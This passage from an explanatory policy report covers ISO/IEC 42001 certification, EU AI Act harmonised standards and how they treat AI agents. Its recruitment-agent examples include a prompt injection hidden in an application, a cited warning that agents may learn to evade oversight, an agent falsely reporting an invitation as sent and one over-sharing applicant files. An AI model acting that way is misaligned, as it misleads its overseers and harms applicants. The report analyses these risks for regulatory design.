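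This is a good defence where a sector has such limits. The hospital's office agent mostly falls outside device rules, so there may be no limits to bring in. A common standard could also require every organisation to state, for each agent, the worst loss or injury it will accept, the highest error rate it will tolerate and how quickly a person can stop the agent. Each organisation would set its own limits, but customers could then compare Shop A with Shop B.

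### What an auditor sees

The audit has two stages. In the first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, the auditor assesses whether the organisation is ready, focusing on the design of its management system. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. At the shop, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment, some refund logs and proof that staff corrected an earlier failure.

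The auditor does not have to attack the agent with planted instructions or measure its error rate. Checking a few refunds would be a poor substitute for those tests. If 1% of refunds are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a mistake.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. If the vendor replaces the model every 60 days, the agent will run on about 18 models over those three years. The certificate remains valid because it covers how the shop handles changes. That is an advantage over a product test, whose results go out of date with each new model. However, up to a year may pass before an outsider checks whether the shop reassessed the risks after a change.

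A customer also needs to read the certificate's scope. Aguardic, a software vendor, warns that buyers often assume a certificate covers more than it does, and advises them to ask whether it includes agents. A shop could certify its management of product recommendations and leave out its refund agent.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for certifiers. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, so that auditors have the necessary expertise and work consistently. National accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. This should make it harder to get a certificate from a certifier who lacks AI expertise, but the audit still doesn't test the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the certifiers'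 own standard includes this caveat.

Some companies claim more for certification in their marketing. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI* (von Maltitz, 2026), the head of 1Stream, a South African company that sells AI voice agents, presents certification as independent verification of trust. *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, claims that the company's certified framework lets customers "entirely bypass" months-long vendor reviews. A hospital that skipped its review would not know what the agent could access or how often it failed. The certificate could reasonably replace some of the hospital's questions about policies and training.

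### Who has a certificate, and is their AI safer?

Adoption appears to be at an early stage. Aventra put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400 in October 2026, but it had a reason to make the group sound exclusive, so the true number may be higher. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Some of the earliest certificates may therefore be older than the rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

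Certification has already spread beyond AI developers. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports that a large law firm was certified in June. Purchasing requirements may spread it further, since the Cloud Security Alliance mentions that some Microsoft suppliers with high-risk AI uses must be certified.

None of this shows that certified organisations run safer AI, and it would currently be hard to find out whether they do. Suppose 10% of uncertified companies have a serious agent failure each year, and certification halves the rate. A one-year study would need about 435 certified companies, and as many similar uncertified ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Aventra's figure is right, there are not enough certified companies in the world. Researchers would also have to account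 for careful companies being more likely to seek certification, which has made the much longer record of ISO/IEC 27001 hard to interpret.

### Standards that could fill in the detail

SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, is working on several documents that could make its requirements more specific. Portail Qualité listed all of these as under development in July 2026:

| Project | Subject | Possible use for the refund agent |
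|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | A common structure for records of refunds and tool calls |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Advice on which refunds a person should approve |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing | Methods for checking the agent before each release |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for reporting incidents | The same fields for every shop that reports a fraud |

The logging standard may be the most useful to an auditor, because it will contain requirements as well as guidance. A resolution by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) defined its scope as common logging capabilities and an information model for recording events. The standard could let the same audit software read logs from a hospital and a shop. The oversight document will contain only guidance, so it is unlikely to require either organization to put a person in charge of any particular action. SC 42 agreed in April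 2023 to put the proposal for this document to a vote (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), and it was still in development more than three years later.

Two newer proposals would bring assessment closer to the agent. One is a framework for describing an AI system that an assessor will examine, and the other covers checking an AI system's "functional correctness". The closing date for voting on the framework is 16 July (ISO, 2026), and voting on the functional correctness proposal closed on 30 April (ISO, 2026). If the projects go ahead, an assessor might eventually check whether the agent pays the right refunds, instead of whether the shop has a procedure for checking them.

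ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 does not appear to have a project devoted to agents. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) mentioned agents only as possible future work. One working group planned to look within 12 months at managing the data that agents use as context, and another hoped to identify potential projects on agents within 36 months. Nannini and colleagues note that terms such as "AI agent" and "agentic system" will keep different meanings in different standards until an amendment to the international terminology is complete.

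The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has moved faster. In May it began work on benchmark criteria for assessing AI agents, according to ITU's *Executive summary* (2026). In July, ITU (2026) wrote to SC 42 about its own agent security programme, and in August it approved a framework for making agents from different suppliers work together. These projects are also horizontal, so a common standard for agents may come from outside SC 42. The danger is that the two bodies will define or test the same thing differently.

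### Are the sector committees building on SC 42's work?

Sector branches are already forming, although most are still proposals. The health terminology project was registered in August 2024 (Genorma, *ISO/IEC AWI 22989-2*), and the space, aviation and tourism committees have made proposals (ISO, 2026).

| Document | Committee | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989-2 | SC 42 | AI terms for health care | Registered, August 2024 |
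| ISO TS 26776 | Space systems | Managing the use of AI in space systems | Voting on the proposal closed, August 2026 |
| ISO TR 27029 | Uncrewed aircraft | Applying existing AI standards to drones | Project approved, August 2026 |
| ISO TS 27086 | Tourism | AI and data about tourist destinations | Voting on the proposal opened, August 2026 |

The health project builds on the common work, since SC 42 is writing it as a second part of its terminology standard. The drone report probably does too, because its stated subject is applying existing AI standards, though these may include documents from other bodies. The drone report is due by August 2029 and, as a technical report, will not set requirements.

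The space proposal concerns the management of AI, which ISO/IEC 42001 already covers, so the committee could write either a short supplement for spacecraft or a second management standard. The tourism proposal is about describing data and is unlikely to conflict with SC 42's work. ISO's blockchain committee has also proposed a framework for "agent trustworthiness", but it is unclear from the title whether "agent" means an AI agent.

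SC 42 shares working groups with ISO's health and finance committees, so it has a better chance of keeping both sectors on common foundations. The finance group is examining which AI standards the industry needs. In its 2025 plan, the health group was considering whether SC 42's general projects, including the one on generative AI risks, needed additional requirements for health care. It also planned a risk management framework for health care AI software "other than medical devices", which could cover the hospital's office agent. If the group writes this framework as a supplement to the common standards, the result would be close to the sector profile that Bisconti and Galisai recommend.

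### Why the certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the Act's quality management duty.

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard mainly covers an organisation's practices, whereas the Act covers the development and use of individual AI systems. A company could therefore have an excellent management system and still sell an agent that fails the Act's requirements.

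Nannini and colleagues argue that the two standards differ more deeply, because ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the European standard manages risks to people outside it. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. But the organisation decides how much weight to give those effects, and it could treat a wrongly refused refund mainly as a risk to its reputation.

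Certification can still save work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will already have done much of what the European standards require, partly because some of them adapt ISO/IEC texts. The shop may never need the presumption, since an agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, and the company selling it would have to prove that it complies even if the company were certified.

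## How do the EU's harmonised standards treat agents?

A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants in the EU will have to show that the agent meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Following harmonised standards should be the easiest way to do this, but by early December 2026 only one of the main standards was ready. That standard and the drafts of the others apply to every sector, and none of them treats agents as a separate kind of system.

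### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 14, for example, requires effective human oversight of a high-risk system but does not list the actions a person must approve. The European Commission described how such a requirement becomes a standard with legal effect in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

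1. *Request.* The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular articles of the Act. It made its first request in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. *Drafting.* A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the text. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials were following the work as observers at the time of the reply. They explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards.
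3. *Comments and approval.* National bodies collect comments on the draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. *Review.* The Commission checks the standard against the Act and a list of quality criteria. For example, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
5. *Citation.* If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover.

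The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### Where each standard stands

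Only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed all five steps. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
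| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
| Rest of the 18229 series | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Working drafts, early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry, from May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft, early 2026 |

The drafts were still changing in 2026. In January, the first part of the 18229 series covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May it covered only logging, although that month's risk management draft still referred to it by its old title. Comment periods also differ between countries. Germany's comment period for the risk management draft ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body.

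The quality management standard, EN 18286, has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) implies by claiming that it "changes everything". A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The provider still has to prove, without a cited standard to rely on, that the recruitment agent keeps adequate logs, resists attacks and allows human oversight.

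CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets no limits on an agent's errors. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Much of this approach resembles ISO 14971, the medical device standard, from which the draft takes its definition of a risk management file. Under the draft, other standards or regulations may require specific methods for a particular system, so a sector could build on it.

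The draft defines harm more broadly than most product safety standards, because it includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury. A recruitment agent that discriminates against applicants causes harm under this definition. Damage to property counts only if it can also injure people or interfere with their rights, so an agent that deletes its owner's sales records may cause no harm under the draft.

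The draft may run into problems at the review stage because it lets providers set the limits. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two companies with very different limits could both follow it, and the Commission wants to avoid arbitrary choices. In a full review of the drafts in February 2025, Commission officials had already found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### Agents as ordinary AI systems

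The draft standards, like the Act, do not use "agent" as a legal category, which Nannini and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice. The Act defines an AI system by what it does, including operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and influencing physical or virtual environments. Agents fit every part of that definition, so lawmakers did not need a new category for them.

There is a good case for this technology-neutral drafting. A definition written around the agents of 2024 might already be out of date, and standards bodies still disagree about what "agent" means. Companies could also redesign or rename a product to escape a narrow definition. Under the current rules, a recruitment agent is high-risk because it screens applicants, whatever its internal design.

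A standard can include tests for agents without making them a legal category. The cybersecurity draft already has a short clause, about a page long, on threats to generative AI models. A similar clause could apply to any system that calls tools or changes outside records. Without one, each provider and assessor has to work out how the general requirements apply to an agent.

### Permissions

Suppose the recruitment agent reads applications, ranks them, books interviews and sends rejections. One application contains hidden instructions to rank that applicant first and email the other applicants' details to an outside address.

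CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, covers inputs designed to make a model go wrong, so the provider would probably have to deal with the hidden text. Ordinary access controls determine whether the agent can email an outside address. The draft treats conventional cybersecurity as necessary but leaves it to other standards. Some of that work falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose first standard appeared in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

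Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing the Act's cybersecurity requirement must address the privileges of a system that uses tools. They infer this from the law, because confidentiality rules prevented them from quoting most of the drafts. They also report that the cybersecurity draft describes open-ended code execution as a risk, but the main classifications of attacks on agents came out too late to influence the January working documents.

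An agent can also misuse its permissions without an attacker, for example by emailing every applicant's file to a manager who asked for only one. The cybersecurity draft focuses on malicious third parties, so this error falls under risk management, where the provider must identify the hazard and choose a control. A single limit on the agent's email access could therefore be relevant to two AI standards and a conventional security standard.

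### Oversight of long chains of actions

A long chain of actions makes oversight time-consuming. If the agent takes 40 steps for each of 500 applicants, it takes 20,000 steps. A recruiter who spent ten seconds checking each step would need almost 56 hours, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

The recruiter could instead review only the 450 rejections, which would take 15 hours at two minutes each. But if the agent misread the required qualifications at the start, every later step may look reasonable. To catch this, the recruiter would need to see which qualification the agent treated as missing and which part of the application it relied on.

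Article 14 does not settle which of these designs is good enough, and the standard on human oversight is not ready to. Nannini and colleagues argue that the standard will have to address the fact that a person sees only a few of an agent's many steps. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. For example, an agent rewarded for speed could learn to prefer actions that need no approval. A standard that required only an approval button would not address this.

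Gardhouse and colleagues go further and consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people. The criticism is fair if oversight means watching each step, but less convincing if a person can block the few actions that matter, such as sending a rejection, and has enough information to judge them.

### Logs across several companies

Logging is the best developed of the four subjects here. The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider decides how much detail is appropriate based on the system's intended purpose and what could go wrong. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm. That could be a long time for a recruitment agent, since rejected applicants may not learn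 about a pattern of discrimination until much later.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. If the agent reports that it has invited an applicant to an interview but never sends the invitation, the provider could choose to log the missing invitation as an event. Logging it would help investigators find false reports of success, which they could miss if the log recorded only completed actions.

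A decision that involves several companies is harder to trace. Suppose the recruitment agent sends an applicant's code to another company's testing agent, receives a score of 41 out of 100 and rejects the applicant. This involves four companies: the developer of the underlying model, the provider of the recruitment agent, the testing company and the employer. The provider's log can record the request and the score, but not why the testing agent gave that score.

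These logs might still meet the draft's traceability test, which is whether an authority or the provider can use them to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The recruitment agent may have done both while passing on another agent's mistake. To explain the rejection, an investigator would also need the testing company's log and a way to match its entries to the provider's.

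ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard that the draft builds on, could make the entries easier to match, but only a contract or a law could give the provider a right to see the testing company's records.

### Drift and substantial modification

An agent's behaviour can change after release even if nobody updates the agent. At first, the recruitment agent shortlists 30% of qualified applicants who have had a career break and 32% of those who have not. Recruiters often overrule it by dropping applicants with breaks, and the agent stores these decisions in its memory. Six months later, the figures are 18% and 34%.

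Under the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. The growing gap between the two groups could affect compliance, because women are more likely to take career breaks. If it does, the change is a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it.

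A provider could plan for it by running the same 1,000 test applications every month and clearing the agent's memory if the gap exceeds five percentage points. This resembles the FDA's change control plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before release, while the provider of a recruitment agent can normally assess its own product.

The provider also has to be able to trace when the gap began to grow and why. It can do this if it keeps every memory entry and records which entries influenced a ranking, but not if the agent keeps rewriting its memory as a short summary and the old versions are lost. The logging draft has a clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification, but the provider still has to recognise which memory changes are such events.

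In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Some of these researchers take part in standards work, so they know the drafts well but also have an interest in seeing standards used. Their conclusion is convincing within its limits, because if nobody can reconstruct how an agent came to behave as it does, the provider cannot show that it still matches the version placed on the market.

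The conclusion does not rule out every agent that learns or remembers. A provider can fix the model version, limit what the agent stores and keep old copies of its memory, though these measures make the agent less flexible.

### An agent without a narrow purpose

The office agent causes the same difficulty under the AI Act as under medical device rules, because its users can give it tasks that its provider never declared. For example, a hospital's personnel manager could ask it to rank applicants for a nursing job, which is the task that makes the recruitment agent high-risk.

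The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that prohibits recruitment in the instructions but advertises the agent's skill at ranking applicants would therefore have a weak defence. If the provider never mentions recruitment, the agent may stay outside the high-risk category. A hospital that uses such an agent for a high-risk purpose can become its legal provider and have to document and assess software it did not build.

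Declaring every possible use would not help much. Under the risk management draft, the provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the context of the intended purpose. For a general agent, that could mean separate criteria for recruitment, credit decisions and school admissions, plus any use that customers create by connecting new tools. The draft also covers foreseeable misuse, including misuse from interaction with other AI systems. Covering foreseeable misuse is useful for a recruitment agent, but for a general agent the list of misuses is almost endless.

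Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The provider of a recruitment agent can complete this inventory, but the provider of an office agent can list only the tools it supplies. It could limit other uses by blocking connections to recruitment or credit systems, though customers who want one agent for everything would probably dislike that.

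Official guidance has not yet resolved the problem. In early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had no guidance specifically on agents, and its help desk called its views on them "only preliminary". The Commission has since released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the guidelines cover complex or interconnected AI systems, which could include groups of agents.

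### Can the standards be adapted to agents?

Nannini and colleagues think the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that the main work is to apply its requirements in detail. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because they think the Act assumes that a provider can define a system's boundaries before release, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. The recruitment agent roughly fits those assumptions if its provider controls its memory and tools, but the general office agent fits none of them well.

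In a report that Nannini and colleagues quote, The Future Society, a policy organisation, similarly predicts that the technical standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at The Future Society, so the two criticisms are not independent. The prediction is also easy to fulfil, because few standards fully address any risk. It will be more useful to ask whether the finished standards specify what an assessor should check when an agent has broad permissions, shares tasks with other agents or remembers past decisions.

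Gardhouse and colleagues also object to the Act's reliance on industry, because companies that help write the standards could weaken the limits on their own agents. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that technology companies dominate the drafting. The Commission replied that, in a survey of JTC 21's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants.

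Outsiders cannot check either account properly. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. An "independent" expert could be a consultant to technology companies. Writing workable tests requires industry experts, as the Commission says, but the public could judge their influence better if it knew who they were.

### The delay and the fast-track

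Delays in preparing the standards have changed the law's timetable. The European Union mentioned these delays in its 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

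CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as temporary and point out that working groups and the public can still comment. Without standards, companies would also face legal duties with no presumption of conformity. But when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a hospital asked for a clause on agents' permissions in the summer of 2026, the first edition could come out without it and still gain legal force.

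This weakens one of the Commission's answers to its critics. When the Ombudsman asked about transparency, the Commission said the enquiry gave anyone a chance to review the drafts. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to do more (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standards (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026), but it would come too late for the current drafts.

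A separate standard for agents would have faced another obstacle. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC's technical board decided in September 2025 to put off proposals for new work, even though it accepted that some met a market need. This let the experts concentrate on the late drafts, but made it harder to start on a subject the Commission had not requested.

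Even with the fast-track, at least two standards will miss the 2026 target. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication on 12 January 2027 and the logging standard on 30 May 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. At the same pace, it would cite the logging standard around the start of September 2027. The provider of a recruitment agent would then have about three months to change what the agent records, and to persuade its suppliers to do the same, before the first high-risk duties apply.

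## Why did the EU move machinery to sector rules but keep medical devices under the common ones?

The AI Act treats the recruitment agent as high-risk because of what employers use it for. An agent can also be high-risk because of the product it is part of, such as a robot or a medical device. In 2026, EU lawmakers argued over whether the makers of such products should follow the Act directly or only the law for their own sector. Machinery makers got sector rules, which medical device makers also wanted but have not got so far.

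Lawmakers considered the arguments for common and sector rules, and decided differently for machinery and medical devices in the same law. The dispute is better evidence about the politics of the choice than about its effect on safety, because the duties in question do not start until August 2028.

### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. If one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system that is the product or a safety component of it is high-risk.

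Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Makers of these products must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Almost none of the Act applies directly to these products. Instead, the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's own law "in due course".

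Two invented products show the difference. One is a warehouse robot with an agent that reads orders, plans the arm's movements and slows the robot when someone comes near. The other is an app with the insulin agent described earlier, which adjusts a patient's dose within a doctor's instructions. Both makers buy the same language model, and both products started out in Section A.

Both sections mix horizontal and sectoral rules. The insulin agent's maker follows the assessment procedure in the device law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. A maker in Section B will eventually have to meet requirements modelled on the Act. In practice, the sections differ in who writes the detailed rules, who can change them later and which parts of the Act are left out.

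### How the deal came about

The European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of the digital omnibus package. Less than a month later, its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) set out a separate reform of the medical device rules. The proposal's full title also mentions a change to the list in the AI Act's Annex I, so lawmakers had two chances to decide whether medical devices belonged under sector rules or the common ones.

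Parliament wanted a bigger change than the Council did. According to *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper from the health campaign group Health Action International, compromise amendments in two committees would have deleted Section A and moved medical devices to Section B. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members argued that the Act's duties could be less stringent for products that sector laws already regulate, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted device makers to keep meeting both sets of requirements. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, reports that the Council's position prevailed.

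Negotiators reached a deal overnight on 6–7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July.

| | Machinery | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Moved to Section B | Still in Section A |
| Source of the AI requirements | Machinery law, once the Commission adds them | The AI Act, alongside device law |
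| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Harmonised standards for the AI requirements | Those for the AI Act, until machinery has its own | Those for the AI Act |
| Main relief for makers | One law to follow | The Commission can limit duties that device law already covers |

The duties for AI in products start a year later than planned. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, they start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

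The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the machinery decision by citing possible overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law, the need for simpler rules and "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector". It does not explain what is specific about them. It also describes the Act as complementing the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", which is hard to reconcile with moving machinery because of overlaps.

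There is no obvious technical reason for the split either. A robot arm can kill a worker and a wrong dose can kill a patient, and a fault in the same model could cause both accidents. A political compromise seems more likely. Parliament got one industry out of Section A and a way to reduce duties for the others, while the Council kept the remaining eleven product laws in that section. Medical devices were probably easier to keep there because a reform of their own rules was already under way.

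### What the move means for a robot

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These rules must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. They must also give a level of protection consistent with the Act.

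The delegated acts have to apply by 2 August 2028, so that machinery does not fall into a gap between the two laws. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by two more. If the Commission adopted the rules at the start of April 2028, the robot's maker might not know until the start of August whether they would take effect. If the Commission missed the deadline, the robot would still have to meet the ordinary machinery safety rules, but not the added requirements for AI.

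Machinery is now exempt from most of the AI Act, but machinery makers will depend on the Act's harmonised standards for some time. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker can follow those harmonised standards and get a presumption of conformity under the machinery law. The robot's maker could therefore use the same logging standard as the insulin agent's maker.

The machinery rules do not have to reflect Article 25 of the AI Act, which could matter a lot for agents. Under that article, a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that break this duty. If the machinery rules leave this duty out, a robot's maker may have a weaker legal claim to find out what changed when its vendor updates the model. The maker would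 still get some information, because the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them.

The rules for the two products could also diverge over time. Suppose lawmakers add a rule on agents' permissions to the AI Act in 2030. It would apply directly to the insulin agent, but it would cover the robot only after someone copied it into the machinery law. Supporters of sector rules could reply that the Commission could then word it for robots, for example by limiting how fast the arm may move without a person's approval.

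### What changed for agents in other products

For products that stay in Section A, the European Parliament and Council tried to reduce duplication in other ways. Most directly, the Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where a product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. It has to specify the products and duties by 2 August 2027.

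For the insulin agent, the Commission might decide that device law already covers risk management well enough. If device law did not require a record of each reading the agent used and each dose it changed, the Commission would have less reason to limit the logging duty. Comparing one duty at a time is more precise than moving a whole industry, and it would keep the AI-specific duties where the sector's law has nothing similar. But deciding whether protection is "equivalent" takes judgement, and device makers may have only a year to prepare once they know which duties remain.

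Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only provides assistance, convenience, automation or better performance, in ways unrelated to safety, does not count, even if it is inside a regulated product.

AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is sold as assistance or automation, as agents usually are. For example, an agent in a gas boiler might adjust the heating to save money. If it can only choose a room temperature between 16 and 22 degrees, a failure will usually just make the room uncomfortable. If it can also change how the burner works, a failure could be dangerous, and it would probably count as a safety component. A software update that gave the agent access to the burner could therefore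 turn an exempt agent into a high-risk one, even if its maker still advertised it as a way to save money.

The new definition makes little difference to the insulin agent. The agent is medical software, so it is itself the product and can count as high-risk without being a safety component.

The amendment also confirms that a maker can add the AI Act's quality management requirements to its existing product quality system. The insulin agent's maker could add them to its ISO 13485 system and use one procedure to accept new versions of the vendor's model, with the clinical and AI tests in one file. This saves paperwork and makes it harder for one team to approve a model that another has rejected. The maker must still do both sets of tests, and the assessor must still examine the AI part of the system.

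The fourth change requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents that help makers comply with both the AI Act and a product law. For the insulin agent, such a document could connect a test for planted instructions with an analysis of how a wrong dose would harm patients. The robot's maker could get a similar document, because the request covers both sections of Annex I.

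These joint documents may take a long time. Lawmakers want them to build on standards that the Commission has already cited, and for the AI Act it has so far cited only the one on quality management. Joint work on logging or cybersecurity will have to wait for JTC 21's standards on those topics, and the only deadline is "without undue delay". Some documents may also be guidance with no presumption of conformity, since the Commission has to request harmonised standards only where appropriate.

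Late standards could cost some makers money. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the company can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or Commission common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside assessor.

The amendment also adds the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that describe what an outside assessor is qualified to check. Some codes are for types of product and others for types of technology, and assessors can combine them. An assessor of the insulin agent might therefore have to show expertise in both medical devices and agents. It is unclear which technology code would apply, because the one that mentions agents is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, and an agent built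 on a language model would also fit the code for generative AI.

National authorities will supervise the insulin agent even if one company makes both the agent and its model. In other fields, the EU's AI Office usually supervises such systems, but lawmakers made an exception for products covered by Annex I. Products in Section A therefore follow the common requirements but are supervised by sector authorities.

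### Where the €600,000 figure comes from

In the best-known estimate, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE claimed that moving machinery to sector rules would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year (*AI omnibus*, press release, 7 May 2026).

DIGITALEUROPE has a clear interest in the move. Its members include 120 large corporations and represent more than 56,000 businesses, and it led a joint letter in which over 50 associations supported the change. It based its €600,000 figure on a March 2025 report on AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. That report came from the German AI Association, another industry body, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. DIGITALEUROPE did not explain how it derived the figure from the report, or how much of the money paid for work that machinery law already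 required.

The wording is also unclear, because it gives a maximum ("up to") for a "typical" company. A cost of €600,000 would be 12% of sales for a company that sells €5 million of machines a year, but 1.5% for one that sells €40 million. Both can count as small or medium-sized under EU rules.

Makers may also face much of the cost again from August 2028, when the machinery law gets its own AI requirements. Suppose the robot's maker expected to spend €600,000 on AI compliance in the first year, including €400,000 for tests, logs and risk analysis that the new machinery rules will also require. The move would then save it €200,000. These numbers are invented, but any real estimate would need the same subtraction, and DIGITALEUROPE did not publish one.

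DIGITALEUROPE also said that manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment". This exaggerates the problem, since the AI Act already made the AI requirements part of each product's existing assessment. The duplication is more likely to come from preparing evidence for two sets of standards and finding an assessor qualified under both laws. The amendment makes it easier to find an assessor for products still in Section A. Existing assessors can check the AI requirements before they are approved under the AI Act, if they meet certain conditions and apply for approval by late January 2028. They can also make a single application for both laws where the product law provides for one.

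The release also cites a projected fall of almost 20% in AI investment. That projection comes from a July 2021 think-tank report, almost three years before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, so it is weak evidence about the law companies now face. The €600,000 figure is more relevant, but it is an interested party's upper limit, not a measured saving.

### Should medical devices have moved too?

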